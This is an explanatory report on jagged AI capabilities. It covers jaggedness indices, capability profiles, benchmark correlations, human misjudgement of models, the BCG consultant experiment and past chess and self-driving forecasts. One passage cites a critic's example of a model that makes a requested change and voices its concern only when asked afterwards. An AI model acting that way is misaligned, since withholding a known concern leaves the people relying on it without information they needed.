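### Cognitive dark matter

Mineault and colleagues use the survey to support a larger theory about "cognitive dark matter", their term for brain functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Language models learn mostly from finished text, which rarely records how the writer noticed a mistake, dropped a bad plan or guessed what a colleague was thinking. Models should therefore be weak at monitoring their own work, changing strategy and understanding other people.

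In one of their examples, the researchers asked three leading models, ten times each, to build a web page with three checkmate puzzles. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but the puzzles were most often invalid. In one, Black was already in check with White to move, which the rules don't allow. In separate sessions, the researchers gave the coding agent Claude Code feedback after each failure, but it kept trying the same approach instead of checking the positions with the chess software it had already loaded.

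The theory also covers long tasks, where a small chance of error at each step adds up. People do better than models because they catch some of their errors. To compare the two, Mineault and colleagues used data from METR, a research organisation that times how long each task takes a skilled person. Their curves have the form

S = 0.5^((t/t₅₀)^k),

where S is the chance of success on a task of length t, and t₅₀ is the length at which half the attempts succeed. A constant risk of failure gives k = 1. They estimated k at about 0.68 for models since GPT-4 and 0.36 for people. Putting those values into the formula gives:

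| | Success at a tenth of t₅₀ | Success at ten times t₅₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure | 93% | 0.1% |
| Models since GPT-4 | 87% | 4% |
| People | 74% | 20% |

The last column supports the theory, because people's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The first column is a problem for the theory, because people on this curve fail a quarter of fairly short tasks, which is odd for skilled workers who monitor themselves well. The human figure may therefore partly reflect how METR ran its tests. The curve also describes only how success changes with task length. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, t₅₀ grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours while k hardly changed, so models became far more capable without closing the gap with people in k.

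For the three tasks here, "dark matter" is mostly a new name for the pattern. The term fits a Waymo that misread a stopped school bus, but it would fit almost any failure of common sense, and nobody used it to predict that one. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without any human games or recordings of players' thinking. Mineault and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is easier to test. They would train models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity, starting with about 500 hours of data. If they are right, this should help with the neglected skills more than the same effort spent on ordinary data, but they haven't yet run the experiment.

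### A limited budget of training effort

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a mathematical theory of uneven AI progress. A language model learns through a long series of small adjustments. For each adjustment, they calculate a skill's share of the training effort by dividing how far that skill moves by the total movement across all skills. In their theory, skills with a larger share improve more, and jaggedness is the variance of the gains across skills.

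AI can improve slowly at a skill because training gives that skill little weight. Suppose training mainly rewards predicting the next word, and long-range planning makes up only 1% of the objective. If training on word prediction also improves planning at 2% of the rate that training directly on planning would, planning advances at about 3% of that rate. Because the training budget is finite, more effort on one skill leaves less for the others, unless the skills overlap enough for progress in one to help another.

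Much of this is true by definition, because Shu and Wei measure effort by how far each adjustment moves a skill. We should therefore expect skills that receive more effort to move further. Their central theorem, that an uneven total of effort must produce uneven gains, also needs an extra condition. For example, two skills could be trained in two stages. The first stage spends 0.8 units of effort on skill A and 0.2 on skill B, and each unit of effort produces one unit of gain. The second spends 0.1 on A and 0.4 on B, but each unit of effort now produces two units of gain. A has received 0.9 units of effort and B has received 0.6, but both have gained 1 unit.

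The theory makes five predictions, two of which would be particularly informative to test. The first is that an early imbalance in effort should predict later unevenness better than model size does. The second is that making a model larger without broadening its objective should raise its scores but leave much of the unevenness. Shu and Wei report no experiments on either, and testing them would first require an agreed list of skills, because the measured shares depend on which skills one counts.

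## How can uneven ability be measured?

To measure how uneven an AI model's ability is, researchers test it on many tasks, compare each result with people's, and calculate how much the comparisons vary. They call unevenness relative to a human baseline *jaggedness*. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on which tasks and people the researchers choose. Most figures published so far are worked examples or describe models that newer ones have replaced.

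### The jaggedness index

The most explicit formula comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first turn each of a model's scores into a distance from the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the model's score on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of people's scores. A z of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the human average. They then clip z to a range from −C to C, with C set at 3 for example, so that one enormous lead doesn't swamp everything else. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks:

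J = √( Σ(z′ − m)² / N ),

where z′ is the clipped score on each task and m is the mean of the clipped scores. J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. It reaches its maximum, C, when half the scores are at the upper limit and half at the lower.

One example uses two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a maths contest for strong high school students, marked out of 15. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples.

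| | Maths score | Maths z | Puzzle score | Puzzle z | Mean z | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two z-scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because Gemini improved more at the puzzles than at maths.

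Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and the numbers should be treated only as that. The maths baseline comes from contest entrants, while the puzzle baseline comes from ordinary people. Most ordinary adults would solve few or no AIME problems, so compared with them both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in maths, making the indexes 2.01 and 1.26. With the original baselines, even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because full marks are 2.50 standard deviations above the mean in maths but only 1.57 in the puzzles.

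People are uneven too, which is why Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of a group. To interpret an index of 0.91, we therefore need to know how uneven people are. If one group of people took both tests, and their scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 14 would have an index at least as high as Gemini 3 Pro's. Only about one in 380 would have an index at least as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

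The index also depends on which tasks are chosen. If the list had contained four maths tests like AIME and one set of puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would have been 1.20 instead of 1.50. Morris and colleagues suggest drawing the list from cognitive abilities such as memory, from practical skills such as coding, or from the tasks people use AI for. Cognitive tests may not predict how well a model does real work. There are too many practical skills to test them all (one European list has about 14,000), and the tasks people use AI for keep changing.

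### Chess, the bar exam and driving

The bar exam suits the method best of the three tasks. Martínez's estimates give GPT-4 a z of 0.29 on the whole exam, compared with first-time candidates. Its percentiles on the two halves of the exam correspond to z values of 0.81 for multiple choice and −0.20 for written work. Treating the halves as separate tasks gives an index of 0.50.

In chess, clipping removes most of the information. If rated players average 1650 with a standard deviation of 300, Magnus Carlsen has a z-score of 3.8 and Stockfish has one between 6.5 and 7.3, depending on the rating list. Clipping at 3 gives both the same score as a grandmaster rated 2550. A higher limit would separate them, but chess would then dominate the index.

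To apply this method to driving, researchers need to know how much crash rates vary from person to person. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would average about 0.049 police-reported crashes a year, so roughly 95% of drivers would have none in any one year. Even if everyone drove equally well, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.22 crashes (√0.049). A perfect record would then be only 0.22 standard deviations better than average, and Waymo's crash rate only 0.15 better. Using ten years of driving data instead of one would raise those figures to 0.70 and 0.48, even though nobody's driving had changed.

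Researchers would need to know the spread of drivers' underlying risk. This spread is hard to estimate because most individual records contain no crashes, and it is probably skewed by a small number of very dangerous drivers. Morris and colleagues mention an alternative formula based on medians, which extreme values affect less. It fails here because more than half of drivers would have no reported crash even in ten years. The median and the typical distance from it are therefore both zero, so the formula divides by zero.

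Combining Stockfish's 3, GPT-4's 0.29 and Waymo's 0.15 gives an index of about 1.3, but no single system has all three scores. GPT-4 has results for two of the tasks. Its chess rating of 6 on the Lichess scale is so far below ordinary players' that its score would almost certainly be clipped at −3, giving an index of about 1.6 for those two tasks. It has no driving record, and counting that as another −3 would lower the index slightly, to 1.55, because two of its three scores would then be equally low.

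### Ten domains of cognition

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) test one model at a time on a fixed list of mental abilities, so the results don't combine different systems. They define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list covers ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

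| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

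The total score doubled, but scores across the ten domains became slightly more uneven. Their standard deviation rose from 27 to 31 points, with each domain marked out of 100. This standard deviation isn't a jaggedness index, because the scores aren't in units of human variation. Each domain's score is also capped at the level of an educated adult, so the total reflects weaknesses but no superhuman strengths. The scores exclude physical skills, and therefore much of driving.

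Several generations of models have appeared since GPT-5, but Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for these two in August 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, though someone could reasonably think that reasoning matters more than speed. They also count long-term memory twice, once for storage and once for retrieval. Merging the two into one domain would raise GPT-5's total to 61%, so counting them separately doesn't matter very much.

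Adding the scores up at all matters more, because a model can then make up for having no long-term memory by being good at maths. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M = ( Σsᵖ / n )^(1/p),

where s is the score in each of the n domains and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gave GPT-5 58% in the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' results. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, and GPT-5 drops to 16%. At p = −1 it has almost nothing left. Fourati averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

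These lower figures are less reliable than they look. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with 0.0001%. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39%, and no memory test is precise enough to justify choosing one replacement over the other. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the lower figure, since an easier set would have matched a different average.

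Whether strengths should offset weaknesses depends on the task. They can on the Uniform Bar Examination, but Japan's bar exam sets minimum scores for individual subjects. Driving is more like the Japanese exam, because excellent lane-keeping doesn't make up for ignoring a police officer. Averaging scores into a single measure of general intelligence applies the same rule to every task.

Some critics doubt that a list of domains could work, however the scores are combined. *A Bad Definition of AGI*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, gives the example of a model that makes a requested change and says it was a bad idea only when asked afterwards. A good hairdresser, by comparison, would raise the concern first. The reply argues that models lack something most people have, but concedes that this is hard to define. Nobody can test the claim without a definition, but the example describes a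 failure that tests in all ten domains could miss.

### Profiles for choosing a tool

An employer deciding where to use a model needs a profile of its separate capabilities more than its overall score. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, built such profiles from 19,535 questions in existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each question demanded of 18 mental capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed and merged the rest into eight. They then estimated each system's level on these eight from the questions it got right and wrong. They compare this to judging a high jumper by the height of the bar, since the percentage of jumps cleared means little without knowing that height.

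Across six systems from Google and OpenAI, the highest average estimates were for factual knowledge (5.59), social cognition (4.08) and language (4.02). The lowest were for planning (1.99), instrumental reasoning about actions and objects (1.22), and object permanence, or keeping track of things that are out of sight (0.29). The estimates varied more between capabilities than between systems. The clearest exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4.25 in planning, where the next best system reached 2.37.

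The differences between systems are easier to trust than the differences between abilities within one system's profile. A demand of 4 on memory isn't necessarily as hard to meet as a demand of 4 on planning, so the levels aren't directly comparable. The systems correctly answered 59.0% of the questions involving factual knowledge and 57.3% of those involving planning, and nearly every question involved both. The large gap between the estimates for these two abilities therefore depends on how well the statistical model separated them. Most of the systems were also small or fairly old, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano.

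Prunty and colleagues then asked employees to choose their most important work activities and divide 100 points among the capabilities each one required. They kept 410 responses. Planning was among the most heavily weighted capabilities for nearly every activity, which puts systems that plan poorly at a disadvantage. They scored a system's suitability with a weighted geometric mean, so a weak capability lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average.

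These profiles don't yet include a comparison with people. Burnell and colleagues propose percentiles for ten mental faculties, which would provide one. Percentiles are safer than z-scores because they don't require people's scores to follow a bell curve. But like clipping, they would hide how far a chess engine is ahead of the best human players.

So far, Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of imaginary systems. They say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). In March 2026 Google announced a Kaggle contest to create the tests the framework needs. Response speed would be a separate measurement, because a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time to respond to it.

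### The case for a single score

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings across about 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

This is the main argument for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sums up a model in one number. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method, which works much like Elo ratings. Each model has a capability c, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s that describes how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

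1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))).

A computer finds the ECI values that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, GPT-4 has 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has 162, with an uncertainty range of 159 to 166. The ECI can put models in order, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing between values comes from the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 needn't be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160.

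It is of little use for Stockfish or Waymo's software, which can't attempt most of the benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

The correlations also overstate how similar the benchmarks are. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and those models can be released years apart. Among children aged five to fifteen, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. A comparison that includes both GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 has much the same problem. Comparing models released in the same few months would probably give lower correlations.

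A single dimension doesn't account for all the variation in models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the weighted sum of benchmarks that captured the most variation between models explained about half of it. A second, barely significant pattern separated out models that were good at computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced maths. These were mainly Anthropic's Claude models, hence "Claudiness". Other researchers have disagreed about the number of underlying abilities. *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three and another that found only one.

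The shared dimension might reflect a single ability that improves performance on all tasks, or developers might be working on many separate skills at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models weren't exceptional at maths.

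### How one factor can coexist with large gaps

A correlation compares models only with one another, not with people. If every model's puzzle score fell by 20 points, the correlation with their maths scores would stay the same. But every model would be further behind people at puzzles, and those already weaker at puzzles than at maths would be more jagged. The Gemini example shows this with just two models. Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tests, so the scores are perfectly correlated, yet both models are much better at maths than at puzzles relative to the human baselines.

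Measuring ability on a single scale becomes a problem when the scale includes people as well as AI models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) added human groups ranging from average people to committees of experts. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single number can't rank people higher on one test and models higher on the other.

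The lab therefore estimated four abilities for each test-taker. These predicted scores left out of the estimation much better than a single ability did. On scientific knowledge, the leading models scored above every human group. The best model got 81% on a chemistry test where experts got 43%, though the test measures recall across the whole field more than the ability to do research. On abstract puzzles, the models had probably overtaken the average person but still scored below experts.

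The human positions are less certain than the models' because few people have taken these tests. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the lab had to assume in advance that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. In four of its ten runs, the analysis reached a different answer that fitted the data equally well, in which the best models were still below the average person at abstract puzzles.

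## What does strength in one task say about general ability?

A strong result in one task shows almost nothing about what else a narrow system can do. For a general-purpose model, it is some evidence of ability in other tasks, but much weaker evidence than it would be for a person. In experiments, people judge a language model's abilities much as they would judge another person's, so they trust it with some tasks it does poorly.

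### Why the inference works for people

People who can pass the bar exam can usually also write a clear letter, plan a journey and notice when a client is upset. Someone who hears that a stranger has passed the exam will therefore assume that she can do these things, and will usually be right. The same inference about a machine requires a different premise, that machines that pass the exam can usually do these things too.

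People can be confident that a stranger who passed the bar exam can also plan a journey, mostly because she is an adult human. Nearly every adult can plan a journey, including those who would fail the exam. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a machine.

A narrow system such as Stockfish can be strong at one task without having general ability. Its skill may not even carry over to a slightly different version of the same task. Davis points out that a beginner at Go might play a whole game on a 20×20 board instead of the usual 19×19 one without noticing. The champion program he describes can represent only 361 points and 362 moves (a stone on any point, or a pass). A programmer could build a version for the larger board, but the program couldn't adapt to it on its own.

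A general-purpose model's strength in one task may or may not indicate general ability. The same model can write an essay, solve an equation and attempt a game of chess, so a test of one ability might reveal something about the others. Models that score higher on one benchmark also tend to score higher on others, but a model that matches lawyers on an exam may not match them at legal work.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

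Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this kind of reasoning directly. They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

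For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's second estimate was the same as their first. When they did change their estimates, the new ones could be badly wrong. Meta's Llama 2 correctly worked out a quantity in economics, which made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it couldn't. It solved a puzzle about where one soccer player ended up after teammates swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed one about whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong.

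Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict people's estimates and used it to compare eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, and worst for users who required 99% confidence. Vafa and colleagues conclude from this that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences.

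The evidence for that conclusion is thin. At the 99% level, the scores were based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The score at that level also depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so GPT-4's low score means its errors were very slightly harder to foresee, not that it made more of them.

Their theoretical argument is stronger. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects, and if questions on each are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. The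 second model still answers more questions correctly, so which is better depends on how much harm a mistake does.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) examined why people make such errors. They hypothesized that people expect AI to find the same things difficult as humans do. If so, people will treat success on a hard problem as a sign of great ability and failure on an easy one as a sign of very little. They tested this with 414 school maths problems, of which ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% and people 67%. ChatGPT's results did not correlate with how difficult people found the problems, but participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' predicted chance of success fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a human.

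In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems to either a person or the AI and saw the result each time. Dreyfuss and Raux chose the problems to give these success rates:

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems people find easy | 78% | 66% |
| Problems people find hard | 23% | 66% |

Participants then chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from the AI alone. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it all the problems and 55% divided the work correctly. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", these figures were 15% and 73%. Only 117 people took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that making an AI seem human encourages people to judge it by human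 standards.

People can also underrate an AI for the same reason. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. After seeing the stranger kind of mistake, 39% of parents asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind, even though most of the chatbot's answers were very useful. A bizarre answer may even be the safer mistake, because a parent will probably notice it.

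Other experiments found related mistakes. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicted other humans' choices much more accurately than an AI's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such mistakes about chatbots partly to their fluent language and partly to their doing tasks that people usually do.

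These experiments mostly used older or unnamed models, and people may have become better judges since then. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that experience won't remove the errors completely, because it remains hard to learn what an AI can do. It adds that large gains on benchmarks may lead organisations to expect similar gains on tasks nobody has tested.

### When consultants relied on GPT-4

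The best-known experiment on uneven AI ability at work is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as a working paper in September 2023. The researchers gave 758 staff at Boston Consulting Group one of two assignments. About half did 18 short tasks to develop and market a new shoe, and the researchers expected GPT-4 to do these well. The others advised a company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts.

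| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand: coherence out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 greatly improved the shoe work but more than doubled the share of wrong recommendations in the brand case. In that case, the interview notes contained details that changed the answer, although the spreadsheet appeared sufficient on its own. Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and that consultants tended to follow it to the wrong conclusion. Their reports were also more persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a manager would have had less warning. The introduction to prompts didn't help with the brand case and may have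 made things worse, though the difference between 71% and 60% could be due to chance.

The result shows that access to AI can make skilled people worse at their own job. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed and pretested the brand case to be hard for GPT-4. Each consultant also did only one of the two assignments, so the experiment didn't test whether seeing GPT-4 do well on the shoe assignment would have led them to trust it on the brand case. A current model might solve that case, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect new models to handle more tasks. The study is therefore better evidence of a kind of mistake people can make with AI than of what AI can't do now.

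### How an average score can mislead

A benchmark score can mislead even a user who makes none of these mistakes, because their work may contain a different mix of tasks. Suppose a model gets 99% of easy tasks and 81% of hard ones right. On a test with equal numbers of each it scores 90%. If 80% of a user's tasks are hard, the model's accuracy on that work is

0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 81% = 84.6%.

The user gets 15.4 wrong answers in every 100 instead of the expected 10. A user with 80% easy tasks would get only 4.6.

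The economics working paper *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) makes this point generally. A system does worse in use than on a benchmark when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. This affects which improvements are worth paying for. In the example, raising accuracy on hard tasks from 81% to 90% would add 4.5 points to the benchmark score but 7.2 points to overall accuracy for the user with mostly hard tasks.

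Gans recommends that AI companies report results by type of task, so that organisations can weight them to match their own work. This would help only where failures follow the categories. Llama 2's two soccer puzzles, for example, would have been in the same category. Many work activities also have no benchmark score to weight. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that OpenAI's GDPval, the broadest benchmark in the study, covers 47.8% of work activities, and that all the study's benchmarks together cover 56.5%.

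An average can also mislead through the way someone calculates it. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions it can answer exactly, and between them it has to estimate, with larger errors on longer spans. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is

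0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. A user who could tolerate an average of 6 metres would wrongly consider the bridge safe if they knew only the 5-metre figure. In Gans's full model, where the pylons stand at random distances, the average span people experience is exactly twice the average across all spans. The simple average misleads users because it counts every span equally. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them would give the right figure.

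Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people would still travel 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain why models can improve on benchmarks and still fail in surprising ways. That result assumes new knowledge arrives in the same pattern as the old. A developer could instead add one pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span. This would take half as many new pylons, make the spans much more even, and reduce the average experienced span to 3.6 metres, compared with 3.4 metres from doubling.

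Users do better if they know where the AI is reliable. Suppose that, in the full model, relying on the AI for every task would bring no benefit on average. By Gans's formula, a user who knew in advance how reliable it was on each task, and used it only where it helped, would still get about a third of the benefit of a perfect AI. Real users have to learn where the AI is reliable from experience, which Gans expects to be slow when tasks differ in many ways.

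### Floor or peak?

One way to define general ability is by a system's performance on its worst task. This makes sense for anyone who wants to hand over a whole job. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an AI has a 99% chance of getting each of the first nine right but only a 20% chance on the tenth. It will complete the job correctly about 18% of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.2). Perfecting the nine strong steps would raise this only to 20%, while improving the weak step to 90% would raise it to 82%.

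If general ability is defined by the floor, meaning the lowest score across a set of tasks, the result depends on which tasks are included. Most people would score close to zero against a chess master or on the bar exam, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A floor is informative only for a stated list of tasks, such as the steps in one job or the skills nearly all adults share. Even then, if an AI system is weak at one of ten steps in a job, an employer can leave that step to a person and automate the other nine.

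Improving AI where it is weakest could therefore affect workers very differently from improving it where it is strongest. Ide and Talamàs (2026) note in *The Turing Valley* that AI developers increasingly want to remove AI's weak spots, and that leading economists fear this would make machines closer substitutes for workers and so reduce the value of human skills.

Others care more about a system's strongest abilities, because a system can have large effects through just one. AlphaFold is useful to biologists although it can't hold a conversation. The argument is particularly strong for misuse, because an attacker can give an AI only the tasks it does well, do the rest themselves and keep trying. If a method works 5% of the time and failures have little consequence for the attacker, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

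The argument is weaker for ordinary work, where strength in one task is valuable only if someone can supply the missing abilities and catch the errors. The consultants' model was excellent at marketing a shoe, but it still led many of them to the wrong brand. A self-driving car's performance also depends heavily on the situations it handles worst, because it can't choose which situations it meets on the road.

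### Are human tests any use for machines?

Davis thinks success on a human test is an unreliable guide to an AI's abilities, because such tests leave out knowledge and skills that their designers can assume people have. A science exam may ask what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but not whether it's possible to fold a watermelon. Exams also give no credit for saying "I don't know", though knowing when to say it is an important skill at work. Davis was writing about systems from around 2020, and current models would almost certainly answer the watermelon question correctly, but his objection doesn't depend on that example.

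In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell adds that human tests are designed for candidates who haven't memorised large parts of the internet. A model can also score well for the wrong reason. One neural network became very accurate at identifying malignant skin lesions partly because photographs of them often included a ruler. In another study Mitchell describes, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple maths problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were slightly small, and all the models they tested did substantially worse. She concludes that benchmark results rarely predict what an AI can do in the real world. "Rarely" seems too strong, since GPT-4 had done well on many exams and also greatly improved the consultants' shoe work.

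The best defence of giving AI human tests is that they come with human results, which most AI benchmarks lack. Tests written for machines can have the same faults, and the kiwi problem was adapted from a question in a standard AI benchmark. Researchers can reduce these faults by using new questions, changing the wording and adding irrelevant details, then giving the altered questions to people as well. Mitchell recommends learning from psychologists who study babies and animals, because they have long used control experiments to rule out other explanations for a correct answer.

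### What broad gains show

Language models have improved at many tasks at once, which suggests that their abilities have something in common. On Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of ten mental domains and lower in none. In the consulting experiment, GPT-4 helped with all four kinds of shoe task (creativity, analysis, writing and persuasion), a range that no narrow system has.

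But these gains may come partly from training on many separate skills, and they don't reach every task, as GPT-5.5's weak chess showed. Someone who knows only that a new model beats its predecessor on most benchmarks can reasonably expect it to do better on an untested task too. They still have to test it to find out whether it does the task as well as a person.

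## What does unevenness mean for forecasts?

Progress on one task is a poor basis for predicting progress on another. Many forecasters expected computer chess champions and driverless cars sooner than they arrived, while some expected good exam results later than they came. The forecast date for general AI also depends heavily on which tasks the forecaster requires it to do.

### Chess forecasts

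In a November 1957 talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) quotes their evidence at length, and it was thin by their own account. One program proved theorems, another could distinguish the letter O from the letter A, one computer played draughts fairly well, and several could play only rudimentary chess.

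Deep Blue beat Kasparov 30 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. The mathematician Richard Bellman had objected to their prediction at the time, and his *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* sarcastically gave forecasters the rule "Never make negative predictions." In a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the talk's predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That description is generous, because he was right that computers would one day play the best chess, but he had said it would take ten years and it took forty.

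The AI researcher John McCarthy made a more modest forecast in 1968. After losing a friendly chess game to the Scottish champion David Levy, he predicted that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet £500 that it wouldn't, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*).

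Levy himself made the opposite mistake and underestimated chess programs. In 1973 he speculated that no program would earn the title of International Master, which he held, before the end of the century. He thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. The program Deep Thought beat him in 1989, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov eight years later. Levy had based his view on the lack of new ideas in computer chess, but faster searching mattered a great deal. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, experts on a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

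### Promises of driverless cars

Several companies promised driverless cars for the years around 2020. Most of these examples come from Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* and Emerj's *Self driving car timeline*:

| Company | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Complete autonomy | About 2017 |
| Cruise | Driverless service in San Francisco | 2019 |
| Baidu | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 |
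| Lyft | Most trips in fully autonomous cars | 2021 |
| Ford | Driverless taxis without steering wheels | 2021 |

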